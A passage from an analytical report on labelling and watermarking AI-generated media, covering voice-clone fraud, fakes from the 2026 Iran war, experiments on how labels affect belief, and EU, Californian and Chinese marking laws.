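Popular software for running open-weight models could make a bigger difference by turning watermarks on by default. Many careless users would leave the setting alone, and the developer could publish a decoder. Default marking would not affect the nudify trade much. Jarvis noticed that supposedly separate bots shared menus, prices and error messages, and thinks some may resell the output of a few larger generators. Those generators could mark all their output, but they have little reason to when their business depends on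 abuse. Payment companies and web hosts probably have more influence over them than any standards body.

### Fraud in calls and private messages

Fraud is almost the reverse of the Grok case, because a notice could prevent the harm if it reached the victim in time. A father who hears his daughter's voice asking for bail money would probably hang up if his phone displayed a warning that the voice was synthetic. But a call doesn't produce a file he could upload or a post that a platform could label, so the warning could come only from the phone or the telephone network, which would have to test the sound during the call.

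Even then, the criminal would need to have used a voice generator that adds a watermark, when they can choose one that doesn't, and the watermark would have to survive the call's compression. Automatic screening of calls would also have the same false-alarm problem as automatic checks in a browser, and it would probably be worse because cloned voices are presumably rare among calls.

Some correct warnings would be unhelpful too, because legitimate callers also use synthetic voices. The father would need to know that a synthetic voice was unusual for this caller. He could find out whether his daughter had really called by ringing her usual number, without any watermark.

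There is little public evidence about which tools fraudsters use, so we can't say how many cloned voices carry marks. Telegram supplies some of the infrastructure for fraud. In *A Large-Scale Study of Telegram Bots*, Tsuchiya, Yu and colleagues (2026) found bots used for financial scams, and malicious bots that served as payment gateways or gave access to AI tools. Victims would rarely see a label on a Telegram post, since they may not know about the channel where the criminal found the tool.

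A victim who recorded the call could later submit the file to OpenAI's public checker, and a positive result might help persuade a bank or the police. Labels might prevent fraud when the fake is public, such as a celebrity video in an investment advertisement. The platform can check such a file before accepting payment, although the study of Meta's brand advertising suggests that disclosure is very rare there.

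### Politics and war

Labels are best suited to political and wartime fakes. These fakes usually depend on deceiving people, they often spread through public posts, and participating platforms have a chance to check them before most people see them.

The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, produced many examples. BBC Verify, a fact-checking team, found that AI-generated videos and satellite pictures making false claims about the war had drawn hundreds of millions of views. On the war's second day *The Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, posted on X a satellite picture that supposedly showed heavy damage to a US naval base in Bahrain. Iran had attacked the base, but the picture was fake. Someone had apparently altered a satellite image from February 2025, since three parked vehicles were in exactly the same places in both. Google's decoder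 found a SynthID watermark in the fake picture.

Fact-checkers found Google's marks in other fakes from the war. The EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, which Iran's embassy in Austria published after an air strike on a school in Minab, contained SynthID. AAP FactCheck's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports the same watermark in a Facebook picture that supposedly showed the body of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. PolitiFact found the Gemini logo still in the corner of some images of American soldiers supposedly captured by Iran. In April Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project, identified another video made with Google's AI. Its creator had also added a visible watermark with a name, which led the fact-checkers to a Facebook account.

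These cases weaken the claim that people who deceive will avoid tools that add marks. We can't use them to estimate what share of wartime fakes carried a mark, because anyone can test for Google's watermark, so fakes made with Google's tools are the easiest to confirm. BBC Verify also lists Sora, Seedance and Grok among the popular tools. Even the marked fakes might not have been labeled on X at the time, since X missed the Gemini picture in Roboin's March test.

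Many wartime falsehoods do not involve AI. Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*, reports that the news agency AFP published more than 500 debunks in the war's first month or so, and that AI played a part in between a fifth and a quarter of them. Perfect labelling of synthetic content would therefore have left at least three-quarters of those false claims unaffected. For instance, a clip of an earlier car accident in Riyadh circulated as a drone attack on the US embassy there. An AI label would not have exposed it, but a signed record of when and where it was filmed might have.

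A label doesn't necessarily stop a fake from spreading either. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) examined two coordinated networks of about 20 accounts each on X. Their posts, most of which may not have involved AI, drew more than a billion views in a month. One AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv received more than 11 million views despite being labeled. Other synthetic videos, including footage of captured American soldiers, had no label. We don't know how many people would have watched the Tel Aviv video without a label, so we can't tell whether the label reduced its audience.

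Marks can also reduce what a fake earns, even if no viewer notices them. X pays some popular accounts based on their posts' views, and its head of product said that 99 percent of the accounts spreading such war videos were trying to profit from these payments. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher, estimated to BBC Verify that X pays 8 to 12 dollars per million views by verified users. At that rate, a fake of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing, which had more than 12 million views before volunteers attached a note, would have earned roughly 100 to 150 dollars even if every viewer was verified. An account therefore needs many such posts to make much money. If X reliably read marks at upload, it could withhold payment from the start.

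X's threat to suspend payments had no obvious early effect. In an AFP report carried by Daily Sabah, Joe Bodnar of ISD said his feeds were "still flooded" with AI-generated content about the war. One paid account's AI clip of a supposed "nuclear-capable" strike on Israel got more views than the post announcing the policy. X didn't tell AFP how many accounts it had penalised.

### Real footage that people doubt

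When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave a press conference on 12 March, a trick of the light made one of his hands appear to have six fingers. People on X took this as proof that the video was AI-generated and that he was dead. One post received nearly five million views. Fact-checkers explained the illusion, but Grok told users that the extra finger was a classic sign of AI, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

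Netanyahu then posted a video from a coffee shop, holding up both hands. Sceptics called that fake too and cited a detection tool that rated it 96.9 percent likely to be AI-generated. Chopra reports that other tools reached the opposite conclusion. A third video, with the American ambassador, also failed to end the speculation.

As with the genuine McConnell photograph, an AI watermark can't settle such a dispute, but a signed original could. If several broadcasters had filmed the press conference with cameras that sign their recordings, anyone could have confirmed that separate devices had captured the same event. A signature from Netanyahu's office would persuade fewer people, since doubters suspected that office of the deception. The prime minister's account had also recently posted a video of him seeming to speak Farsi. The EBU reports that the pictures were real but the voice was AI-generated,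 and an accurate manifest could have recorded both facts.

Ordinary witnesses are in a weaker position than heads of government. After the strike in Minab, people accused Spain's public broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake photograph of the destruction. For hours, Grok's replies repeatedly described the picture as old, while others linked it to a 2021 attack in Kabul. A news organisation's signature would have shown who published the picture in 2026, but not when it was taken. Proving that would require a trustworthy date from the moment of capture, and few phones sign photographs by default. A fingerprint search that found no earlier copy would have been weaker evidence that the picture was new, but it would have worked for any camera.

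The schoolbag picture is a more complicated case because children did die at the school it was said to show. A label would have been correct, but it might have led some people to doubt the attack itself. One Reddit user replied that the image was probably edited, "but the meaning is real". Signed photographs from the site would have given people better images to share.

### How many views would carry a label

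For harms that depend on deception, a useful measure is the share of synthetic views that carry a label. If we ignore labels that posters add and labels based on detection software, we can estimate it by multiplying three numbers:

share of views with a label = share made with marking tools × share of those seen on participating platforms × share of those that get a label

Suppose that marking tools make half of the synthetic media people see, that 70 percent of the views of this material are on participating platforms, and that those platforms label 45 percent of them. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured all three for the same set of posts. The result is

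0.5 × 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.1575, or about 16 percent.

If marking tools make only a tenth of the material, it is

0.1 × 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.0315, or about 3 percent.

The assumed labelling rate of 45 percent is lower than the 61 percent in September's test uploads because files in circulation have often lost some of their marks. It is higher than the one-third that researchers found for risky deepfakes in circulation because that group included fakes that never had a mark. Using the one-third figure here would count those fakes twice.

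Perfect labelling by the participating platforms would raise the first result to 35 percent but the second only to 7 percent. Better labelling therefore helps most against harms in which people use the popular commercial tools. The wartime cases suggest that political fakes may be among these harms, while the 4chan data suggest that many sexual images are made with other tools. Viewers who check files themselves could raise either figure, but they now run far too few checks to change it much.

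### What a ban does to unlabelled views

The same numbers help show whether banning an account could backfire by driving its audience to a service without labels. Suppose an account posts only synthetic media and gets 1,000,000 views a week on a participating platform. If half of the views are of marked items and the platform labels 45 percent of those, 225,000 views are labelled and 775,000 are not.

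Now suppose the platform bans the account, and 200,000 of the weekly views follow it to a service that labels nothing. Unlabelled views fall from 775,000 to 200,000, even though the labelled share also falls, from 22.5 percent to zero. The ban prevents 620,000 unlabelled views, while 45,000 of the views that moved lose the label they would have had on the old platform.

The ban would increase unlabelled views only if more than 77.5 percent of the views followed the account. The assumed 20 percent is already high compared with the 5.9 percent in the study of far-right YouTubers, although the 5.9 percent excludes Telegram.

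In general, the break-even point is one minus the share of the account's views that had a label before the ban, so it falls as labelling improves. If every item had a mark and the platform labelled 90 percent of them, only 100,000 views would be unlabelled before the ban, and a ban that moved 200,000 views elsewhere would double that number. A platform that labels well therefore has less reason to ban an account merely for posting synthetic media.

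The calculation also assumes that nothing takes the banned account's place, but people who stay will watch something else. If a tenth of the 800,000 views that didn't follow the account went to other unlabelled synthetic posts, the ban would still remove 495,000 unlabelled views overall.

Counting only unlabelled views makes sense for a war hoax but not for an account that posts fake nudes, because a label does little for the women in the pictures. For them the relevant number is total views, which the ban would cut from 1,000,000 to 200,000 however well the platform labels posts.

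## What labels, and their absence, do to belief

A label can limit deception only if it makes people less willing to believe the post. In most experiments it does, but only slightly. In some of these experiments, labels also made people doubt true posts, or trust posts that had no label.

### Belief in labelled fakes

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw the post alone and others saw it with one of several labels. After a short unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

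On average, a label lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The effect varied somewhat with the wording: in the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. If half of the people who see an unlabelled post believe it, and their answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.14 would leave about 44 percent believing it and an effect of 0.25 about 40 percent.

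Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found a somewhat larger effect in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a study of 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Participants viewed 12 Instagram-style posts, half of them with AI images, and rated whether the events shown had really happened. The "AI-generated" label lowered these ratings by 0.27 standard deviations and a "Misleading" label by 0.28. The small print under both labels mentioned AI, which makes the similar results less surprising.

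Labels are better at telling people how a picture was made than at changing what they believe about the world. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments with political images, in which labels made people see less human involvement in a picture but did not affect whether they thought it was truthful.

A fake can also influence people who know that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or a moral wrong. The video still influenced participants they had warned beforehand. The three experiments were small, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a fake witness accused someone of a crime, and giving participants further reasons to distrust the witness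 did not make the warning more effective.

Labels seem to have even less effect on written arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans. The messages persuaded people just as well with an AI label as without one, although most of the people who saw a label believed it. This may be sensible, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

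Labels probably have less effect in a real feed than in these experiments. The researchers asked participants to judge each post and put the labels where they would be seen. People scrolling through a feed spend a few seconds on a post, and some platforms hide the label in its description.

### Sharing and engagement

Wittenberg and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to share the post. On average, the labels lowered this intention by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second, but labels that said only that AI had made the image had little effect. *It Works When It Works* found no effect on intended engagement. People share posts because they are funny or fit their politics, so believing a post slightly less may not change whether they share it.

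*Made with AI* (2025), which analysed engagement after TikTok introduced AI disclosures and added six experiments, found that disclosures reduced engagement. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, a summary for marketers, reports that posts with disclosures got 7 to 8 percent fewer likes in an analysis of about a million TikTok posts. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, a thesis on 12,315 TikTok and YouTube videos, found only small differences in engagement between labelled and unlabelled videos.

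The drop in *Made with AI* happened because viewers thought the creator had made less effort, which weakened the one-sided bond that people form with creators they follow. Worries about manipulation did not cause it. An anonymous account that posts a fake air strike has little of that bond to lose, so it may lose fewer likes from a label than an honest creator would. Losing likes gives the honest creator a reason not to disclose.

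### True posts that carry a label

Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading posts, so they could not tell whether labels helped people judge a claim or made them doubt anything labeled. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, designed a survey to separate these two effects. Their 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the European Union, each judged 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a real photograph or an AI image.

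One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI image, and one saw labels of which a third were wrong. People rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it did not. The gain is small, partly because most people rejected these claims even without labels.

The groups with labels did worse than the unlabelled group in two other cases: they were more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to accept false claims with real photographs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people took a label to mean "false" and no label to mean "true" instead of thinking harder about the claim.

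Overall, the labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their score on d′, a measure of this ability where zero means guessing, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, that is a fall from about 59 percent correct to 58 percent, and the result was only just statistically significant. Even so, 58 percent of participants who saw labels thought the labels had affected their answers, and 76 percent wanted them on real platforms.

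Other studies also found that labels reduce belief in true posts. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found, in two experiments with 11,044 people, that a label on an AI image lowered belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Altay and Gilardi found the same effect for news headlines in 2024, which occurred because readers assumed that AI had written the whole story. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label lowered an article's perceived accuracy in a sample drawn to represent British adults, but had few wider effects.

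According to The Debrief, an experiment with more than 400 people found that an AI label made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible. This conflicts with most of the work on images, so I would not rely on it until someone replicates the experiment.

### Posts without a label

The critics' worry that people will trust whatever has no label goes back to research on fact-checking. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues reported that putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings, possibly because readers assumed those had passed a check. They called this the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues calculated that this increase in belief was about a third the size of the drop in belief in the headlines with warnings.

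Some extra trust in unlabeled pictures is reasonable when a platform labels some fakes. Suppose a viewer thinks a picture is equally likely to be real or fake, and knows that the platform labels a third of fakes. If the picture has no label, the chance it is fake falls from 50 to 40 percent. On a service that labels nothing, the chance should stay at 50 percent. Viewers will trust unlabeled pictures too much if they overestimate the share of fakes a platform labels, or apply what they learned on Instagram to a Telegram channel.

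Four studies have tested whether AI labels have a similar effect on images.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Effect on unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 German Instagram users | Whether the event shown had happened | Rose by 0.057 standard deviations |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 people in the US and EU | Whether the post's claim was true | More belief in false claims with real photographs; no detectable change for true claims with real photographs |
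| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | 11,044 people across two experiments | Whether the content was authentic | Rose |
| *It Works When It Works* | An online sample | Whether a human had made a synthetic image | Close to zero |

The last study explains its result by two effects that cancel out. Seeing labels led people to infer that unlabelled images were authentic, but it also made them more sceptical of images in general.

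The studies disagree less than the table suggests. *It Works When It Works* looked at unlabelled synthetic images. When Pawelczyk and colleagues separated their images by type, the rise in credibility was statistically significant only for real photographs. The rise for unlabelled AI images was about half as large and could have been due to chance, although the sample was too small to establish that the two rises differ. Labels may therefore add little to the credibility of an unlabelled AI fake.

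I worry more about the extra belief in false claims illustrated with real photographs. Many wartime falsehoods use real footage, like the old clip of a car accident that passed for a drone attack, so they would never get an AI label. If labels make such claims more believable, they could do harm even on a platform that labels every synthetic image correctly. However, Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines, so it may be specific to pictures.

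We can use Pawelczyk and colleagues' figures to estimate how many fakes a platform must label before labels do more good than harm. On their scale, 0 means that the event definitely did not happen and 1 that it definitely did. A label lowered the rating of an AI image by about 0.091, and having seen labels elsewhere raised the rating of an unlabelled image by about 0.019. If a platform labels a share *c* of its fakes, the average rating of a fake changes by

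0.019 × (1 − *c*) − 0.091 × *c*.

This is zero when *c* is about 17 percent. Below that, labels make fakes more believable on average. The break-even share is about 11 percent with the smaller estimate of 0.011, which is for unlabelled AI images alone.

Platforms labelled a third of the risky deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in circulation, which is above both thresholds. But in the earlier illustrative calculation, which included views on services that don't take part, only 3 to 16 percent of synthetic views carried labels. At that level the benefit could disappear. The break-even calculation is crude because participants saw labels on half of the AI images. People who rarely see labels may infer less from their absence, which would lower the break-even share.

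### Real evidence that someone calls fake

The liar's dividend is what someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, published online in early 2024, the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno described real scandals to more than 15,000 American adults in five survey experiments and varied how the politician responded. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised.

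The tactic worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed against video, possibly because people then thought video was hard to fake. Realistic AI video has since become cheap to make, so liars may now have more success against video than this result suggests.

Politicians have tried dismissing videos as AI-generated. In September 2025, Donald Trump said a video showing items thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his team had indicated it was real, according to an Associated Press report that *CivicBench* (2026) cites.

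Dismissing a recording as AI-generated doesn't always work. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case from Sudan in which a man named Ardol tweeted that opponents had used AI and public voice samples to fabricate a recording. Most commenters rejected this, pointing to inside jokes and local jargon that they thought AI could not produce at the time. Commenters are not a random sample, and their reasoning would be weaker now that AI is better at imitating people. Still, Schellmann and Kshirsagar seem too pessimistic when they write that the accusation "reliably" benefits the person who makes it.

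In Iran, suspicion of AI has helped a state as well as individual politicians. Young and colleagues cite "How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran", an article Mahsa Alimardani published in *The Atlantic* in January 2026, after protests there. It argues that AI manipulation, and even the suspicion of it, serves those with the most to hide. Doubt also spread after the war began, when people accused broadcasters of faking a real photograph of the bombed school in Minab. The accusation could help anyone on either side who wanted to play down the deaths.

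General warnings about fakes may increase the liar's dividend. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, a 2023 experiment, participants watched four real videos and one deepfake. Among those told that at least one video was fake, just 21.6 percent flagged only the deepfake, and nearly half flagged more than one video. Labels on individual posts are more precise, but people who see them are suspicious too. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 67 percent of people who had seen only correct labels said they had noticed AI images that had no label, though the question may have prompted that answer.

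Suspicion may also drive readers away from news organisations. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. People who thought their image was AI were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. The researchers randomised only the images, so some of these people may already have distrusted the outlet. Labelling the AI image did little to correct mistakes about where the pictures came from.

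### A small edit that discredits a real photograph

Someone who wants to discredit a photograph can also give it a genuine AI mark. Young and colleagues describe this "reversal" attack. Suppose the station really did burn, and an attacker downloads a news agency's photograph of the fire, uploads it to an AI editor and erases a litter bin. The editor signs a manifest that correctly says AI changed part of the picture, and adds its watermark. Every mark is accurate, but a hurried viewer may conclude that the fire never happened.

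The damage depends on the checker. A good one reads the manifest, shows a thumbnail of the original photograph and highlights where the bin was, so the viewer can see that the edit doesn't matter. A poor one reads only the watermark and reports that AI generated or modified the picture.

On a platform that re-encodes files, viewers are likely to get the poor result. Telegram's compression deletes the manifest but usually leaves the watermark that makes the photograph look fake. A checker that reports only whether there is a watermark will give the station photograph the same result as an invented fire. A checker that used the watermark to find a stored copy of the manifest could show the original again, but Young and colleagues advise showing the public only high-confidence results, which would rule this out. I think following that advice here would protect the attacker.

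It is unclear how much a false AI label would change what people believe. *It Works When It Works* found that labels made pictures seem less human-made whether or not AI had produced them, so a false label can change beliefs about a photograph's origin. Höltervennhoff and colleagues did not detect an effect of wrong labels on belief in claims that came with real photographs, but only two of the six photographs of each kind had a wrong label. Partisans who post screenshots from AI detectors may also be more persuasive than a small notice in a survey.

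An attacker could also do the reverse by stripping the marks from an AI image, photographing or capturing it again, and signing it with a stolen certificate as a camera original. Nikon's flying pug incident showed that this is practical.

### Witnesses whose cameras do not sign

Certifying real media helps people who can sign what they film. In *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide*, a March 2025 post that Young and colleagues cite, WITNESS worries that audiences who get used to credentials will disbelieve people who film abuses on ordinary phones. Some of these people can't afford a device that signs footage, and others avoid one because the provenance record might identify them.

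Pennycook and colleagues found that when they put a "verified" mark on some true headlines, people stopped giving extra trust to unmarked ones. If signed photographs became common, the same could happen to pictures. Unlabeled fakes would lose extra trust they don't deserve, but a witness's unsigned video would lose that trust too, because the viewer sees no mark on either.

The usual reply is that tools can say "unknown" instead of implying "fake". Young and colleagues suggest that, if people begin to distrust pictures without provenance, checkers should consider a result stating that provenance "cannot be asserted". They mention footage of atrocities as a case where investigators may have to rely on other evidence. This is the right approach for a checker, but when it finds no record for an uploaded video, it should also show a note saying that most genuine videos have none.

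An "unknown" result would work less well as a notice in a feed. So few news photographs carry C2PA data that nearly every genuine picture would be marked "unknown", and viewers would soon ignore the notice or learn to distrust everything. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 760 people on imitations of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili, in which ambiguous AI labels made people avoid content more than clear labels or no label did. "Unknown" is not quite an ambiguous AI label, but a nervous viewer might treat it as one. Journalists at the workshop that Schellmann and Kshirsagar describe also found even a 70 percent confidence score unhelpful, because they and their readers want a yes or no.

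For a witness, other evidence will usually matter more than the wording of a notice. Other people's footage of the same event, a recognisable building and an early archived copy can all support an unsigned video.

### People the experiments left out

None of these experiments set out to recruit users of Telegram, Gab or another low-moderation platform. The Sudanese study comes closest because it analysed replies on X, but those replies responded to a politically charged claim, not to labels. Several of the others used paid online panels. Only 27 of Pawelczyk and colleagues' 877 participants placed themselves on the political right, although much of the research on who switches platforms after bans concerns the far right.

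We therefore don't know whether people who prefer these platforms respond to labels as others do. They may see a label as one more attempt by a large company to control them, and believe the post more. But Wittenberg and colleagues note, from research on fact-checking, that warnings generally reduce belief even among people predisposed to think the warnings biased. I think labels are more likely to reduce belief less in this group than in the general public than to increase it, but this is a guess.

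What users conclude from missing labels matters more on a service that shows none. Someone who uses Instagram in the morning and Telegram in the evening might carry over the habit of trusting unlabelled pictures, and Telegram has no labels to offset this by raising doubts about fakes. The experiments showed people a single feed for a few minutes, so they didn't test whether the habit carries over.

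Researchers could test this cheaply by recruiting Telegram users, showing half of them an Instagram-style feed with AI labels and the other half the same feed without labels, and then asking both groups to judge the same unlabelled posts from a Telegram channel. If the habit carries over fully, Pawelczyk and colleagues' figures suggest that belief would rise by one or two points on a 100-point scale. A study would need thousands of participants to detect that, and the true effect may be zero.

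## How far the law reaches platforms and tools that stay out

Several governments now require some companies to mark or label synthetic media. The laws differ mainly in whom they bind. The European Union puts most of the duty on companies that offer AI generators. California also covers large platforms and websites that host downloadable models. China covers nearly everyone who handles a file between its creation and the viewer.

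### The European Union's marking rules

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes two relevant duties. A company that offers an AI generator must mark its images, video, sound and text so that software can recognise them as synthetic. Anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake must disclose this to viewers in a notice they can see or hear without special tools. Fines for breaking either rule can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Generators that were on the market before August had until 2 December to add marks, so the marking duty has only just begun to apply to most of the well-known ones.

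The law changed what some companies do even before that deadline. Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice and began marking Claude's output everywhere, according to an August report, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) describes a narrower watermark, only for output generated in the EU, so a propaganda post that someone writes with ChatGPT in another region carries no watermark when it reaches a European reader on Telegram.

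Foreign companies must comply if they offer a generator in the EU or if people use its output there. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make an exception for a generator that nobody offers in the EU and whose output arrives there only by incidental or unforeseeable routes.

The exemption for private individuals matters more. The Commission gives the example of people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media, but it counts anyone who regularly earns money this way as a professional. Someone who regularly earns money from X's payments for war videos would therefore have to label any fakes, at least if they expected Europeans to see them, while someone who posted the burning station as a prank would not. To enforce the rule against paid accounts, a regulator would first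 have to find out who runs them.

Platforms that only carry other people's files have no duties under Article 50 of the AI Act. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks, but Telegram does not break the Act if it keeps deleting manifests when it compresses photos.

The Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including risks to elections. One measure it lists is prominently marking fakes that look authentic, whichever technology produced them. This is broader than the AI Act, since it would cover a fake made in Photoshop. It is also less strict, because platforms choose which measures to take, although fines can reach 6 percent of turnover. X is above the threshold, but Telegram reported about 41 million EU users in early 2024, just below it.

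### The code and the companies missing from it

The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to show companies how to comply with Article 50. Its signatories promise to put both signed metadata and a watermark in most kinds of output. They also promise to offer free detectors and forbid users from stripping the marks, according to IPTC. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors work together, either through a common standard for passing on queries or through a readable pointer in the file to the right detector. With the pointer, the Telegram subscriber would not have to guess which company's website to try.

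About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) listed 266 on 18 November. But only 103 of them signed the section on marking, and many of these are small firms in recruitment, translation or advertising. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed that section. The list does not include xAI, X, TikTok, Telegram, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney or Stability AI.

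Article 50 binds xAI whether or not it signs the code of practice. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says that companies outside the code must show in some other way that they comply, and may receive more requests for information. A company that hasn't signed may still mark its output. Adobe's and Apple's tools, for example, already mark some pictures.

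Of the three open-weight model families behind most of the sexual fakes in the 4chan study, only Flux has a developer, Black Forest Labs, on the list of signatories. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, and Alibaba, which makes Wan, are not on it. Even if all three had signed, the code would not have bound them to mark the files people download. The Commission distinguishes between an AI system, such as an app or website that produces pictures, and the model inside it. Article 50 requires an open-source system to mark its output but places no obligations on someone who publishes only the model.

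The first draft of the code suggested that developers embed marks in the weights of open models during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that this draft placed firm obligations on model makers who signed, while the final version only encourages them to take such steps. The firm attributes the change to the wording of Article 50, which covers AI systems but not models. The code also only encourages platforms to keep metadata.

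This leaves a gap when someone runs a model at home. The developer published a model rather than a system, the user is a private individual, and the platform only hosts the file. If the burning station was made this way, nobody broke Article 50. The article does apply when someone turns the model into a service under their own name, as the operator of a Telegram nudify bot does. That operator must mark every picture and now also faces a much heavier rule.

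### The EU ban on nudify tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned tools that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and tools that make child sexual abuse material. Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a toolmaker breaks the law if such images are the tool's intended purpose, or if the tool lacks adequate safeguards and the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification.

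A nudify bot meets the first condition. Grok as it worked in early January probably met the second, since anyone could get such pictures with one request. Open-weight image models are harder to place. Many need an add-on trained on the victim's face to produce what the user wants, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as a significant modification. The ban also covers professional users but not private ones, so national criminal law has to cover cases such as a pupil making a fake nude of a classmate. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing such fakes a crime.

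The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A nudify business with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €140,000. An operator who can rebuild a bot within hours might accept that as a business expense, and the authorities might not be able to identify the operator.

### California

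California's AI Transparency Act has applied to toolmakers since 2 August 2026. It covers generators with more than a million monthly users, so it leaves out the nudify bot with almost 60,000. Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that the companies covered must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio and let users add a visible one. The act does not cover text, according to the National Law Review.

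The more novel duties begin on 1 January 2027. Large platforms will have to detect provenance data in the files they distribute, tell users when reliable data is available, and refrain from knowingly stripping it where technically feasible. Mayer Brown (2025) gives the threshold as more than two million monthly users, far below the EU's 45 million, and the definition includes mass messaging services. The definition covers X and Telegram, and also 4chan if the site's claim of more than 20 million monthly visitors is right.

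However, the bill text of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* only requires platforms to detect data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. C2PA manifests should qualify, but SynthID probably does not because it is one company's technology. A platform may therefore not have to detect anything in a screenshot of the burning station that has lost its manifest but kept its watermark. The law will help most with files that arrive straight from the generator. Late amendments in September 2025 also weakened the bill by removing several duties on platforms and device makers, according to a California Legislature (2025) analysis.

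Also from January 2027, websites that let Californians download generators may not knowingly offer ones that fail to make the required disclosures. Of these laws, this rule comes closest to regulating open-weight models at their source, because a few popular hosts distribute most of them. But the archive that supplied 4chan's users has little reason to comply. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and recorders must make new devices that add provenance data by default.

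AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* lists a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. At one violation a day, a platform that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million. That might close a small forum, but X or Telegram could afford it indefinitely. Only state authorities can sue, so a person harmed by an unlabelled fake cannot.

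### China, India, South Korea and the US removal law

| Law | Whom it binds | In force | Penalty | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Toolmakers, platforms, app stores and users | 1 September 2025 | Set by existing Chinese laws | Services that do not operate in mainland China |
| India's amended IT rules | Services that offer generators; platforms, with extra duties above 5 million registered users | 20 February 2026 | Loss of legal protection for what users post | Smaller platforms, from the duty to verify users' declarations |
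| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that offer AI products or services | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year | Ordinary users, and platforms that only carry files |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images without consent; platforms for user posts | May 2025 for people, May 2026 for platforms | Prison for people; civil penalties for platforms | Toolmakers, email services and internet providers |

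China's system is the only one that covers a file from its creation to its distribution. The generator must write a hidden label into the metadata, and add a visible one where the public might be misled. A platform must then check the metadata and show a notice if it finds the label. If there is no label but the user declares the post synthetic, the platform marks it as possibly synthetic. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it marks the post as suspected. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate synthetic content and check their labelling, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. On paper, these duties address most of the failures described earlier. But China blocks Telegram and X, so its system provides little evidence about services that refuse to comply.

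India asks large platforms to do something similar, by requiring a declaration from each user and verifying it with technical tools. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled fakes through can lose its protection from liability for users' posts. For a company with staff in India, that could be worse than a fine, because it exposes the company to lawsuits and prosecutions over anything its users publish. It matters much less to a forum with no Indian office.

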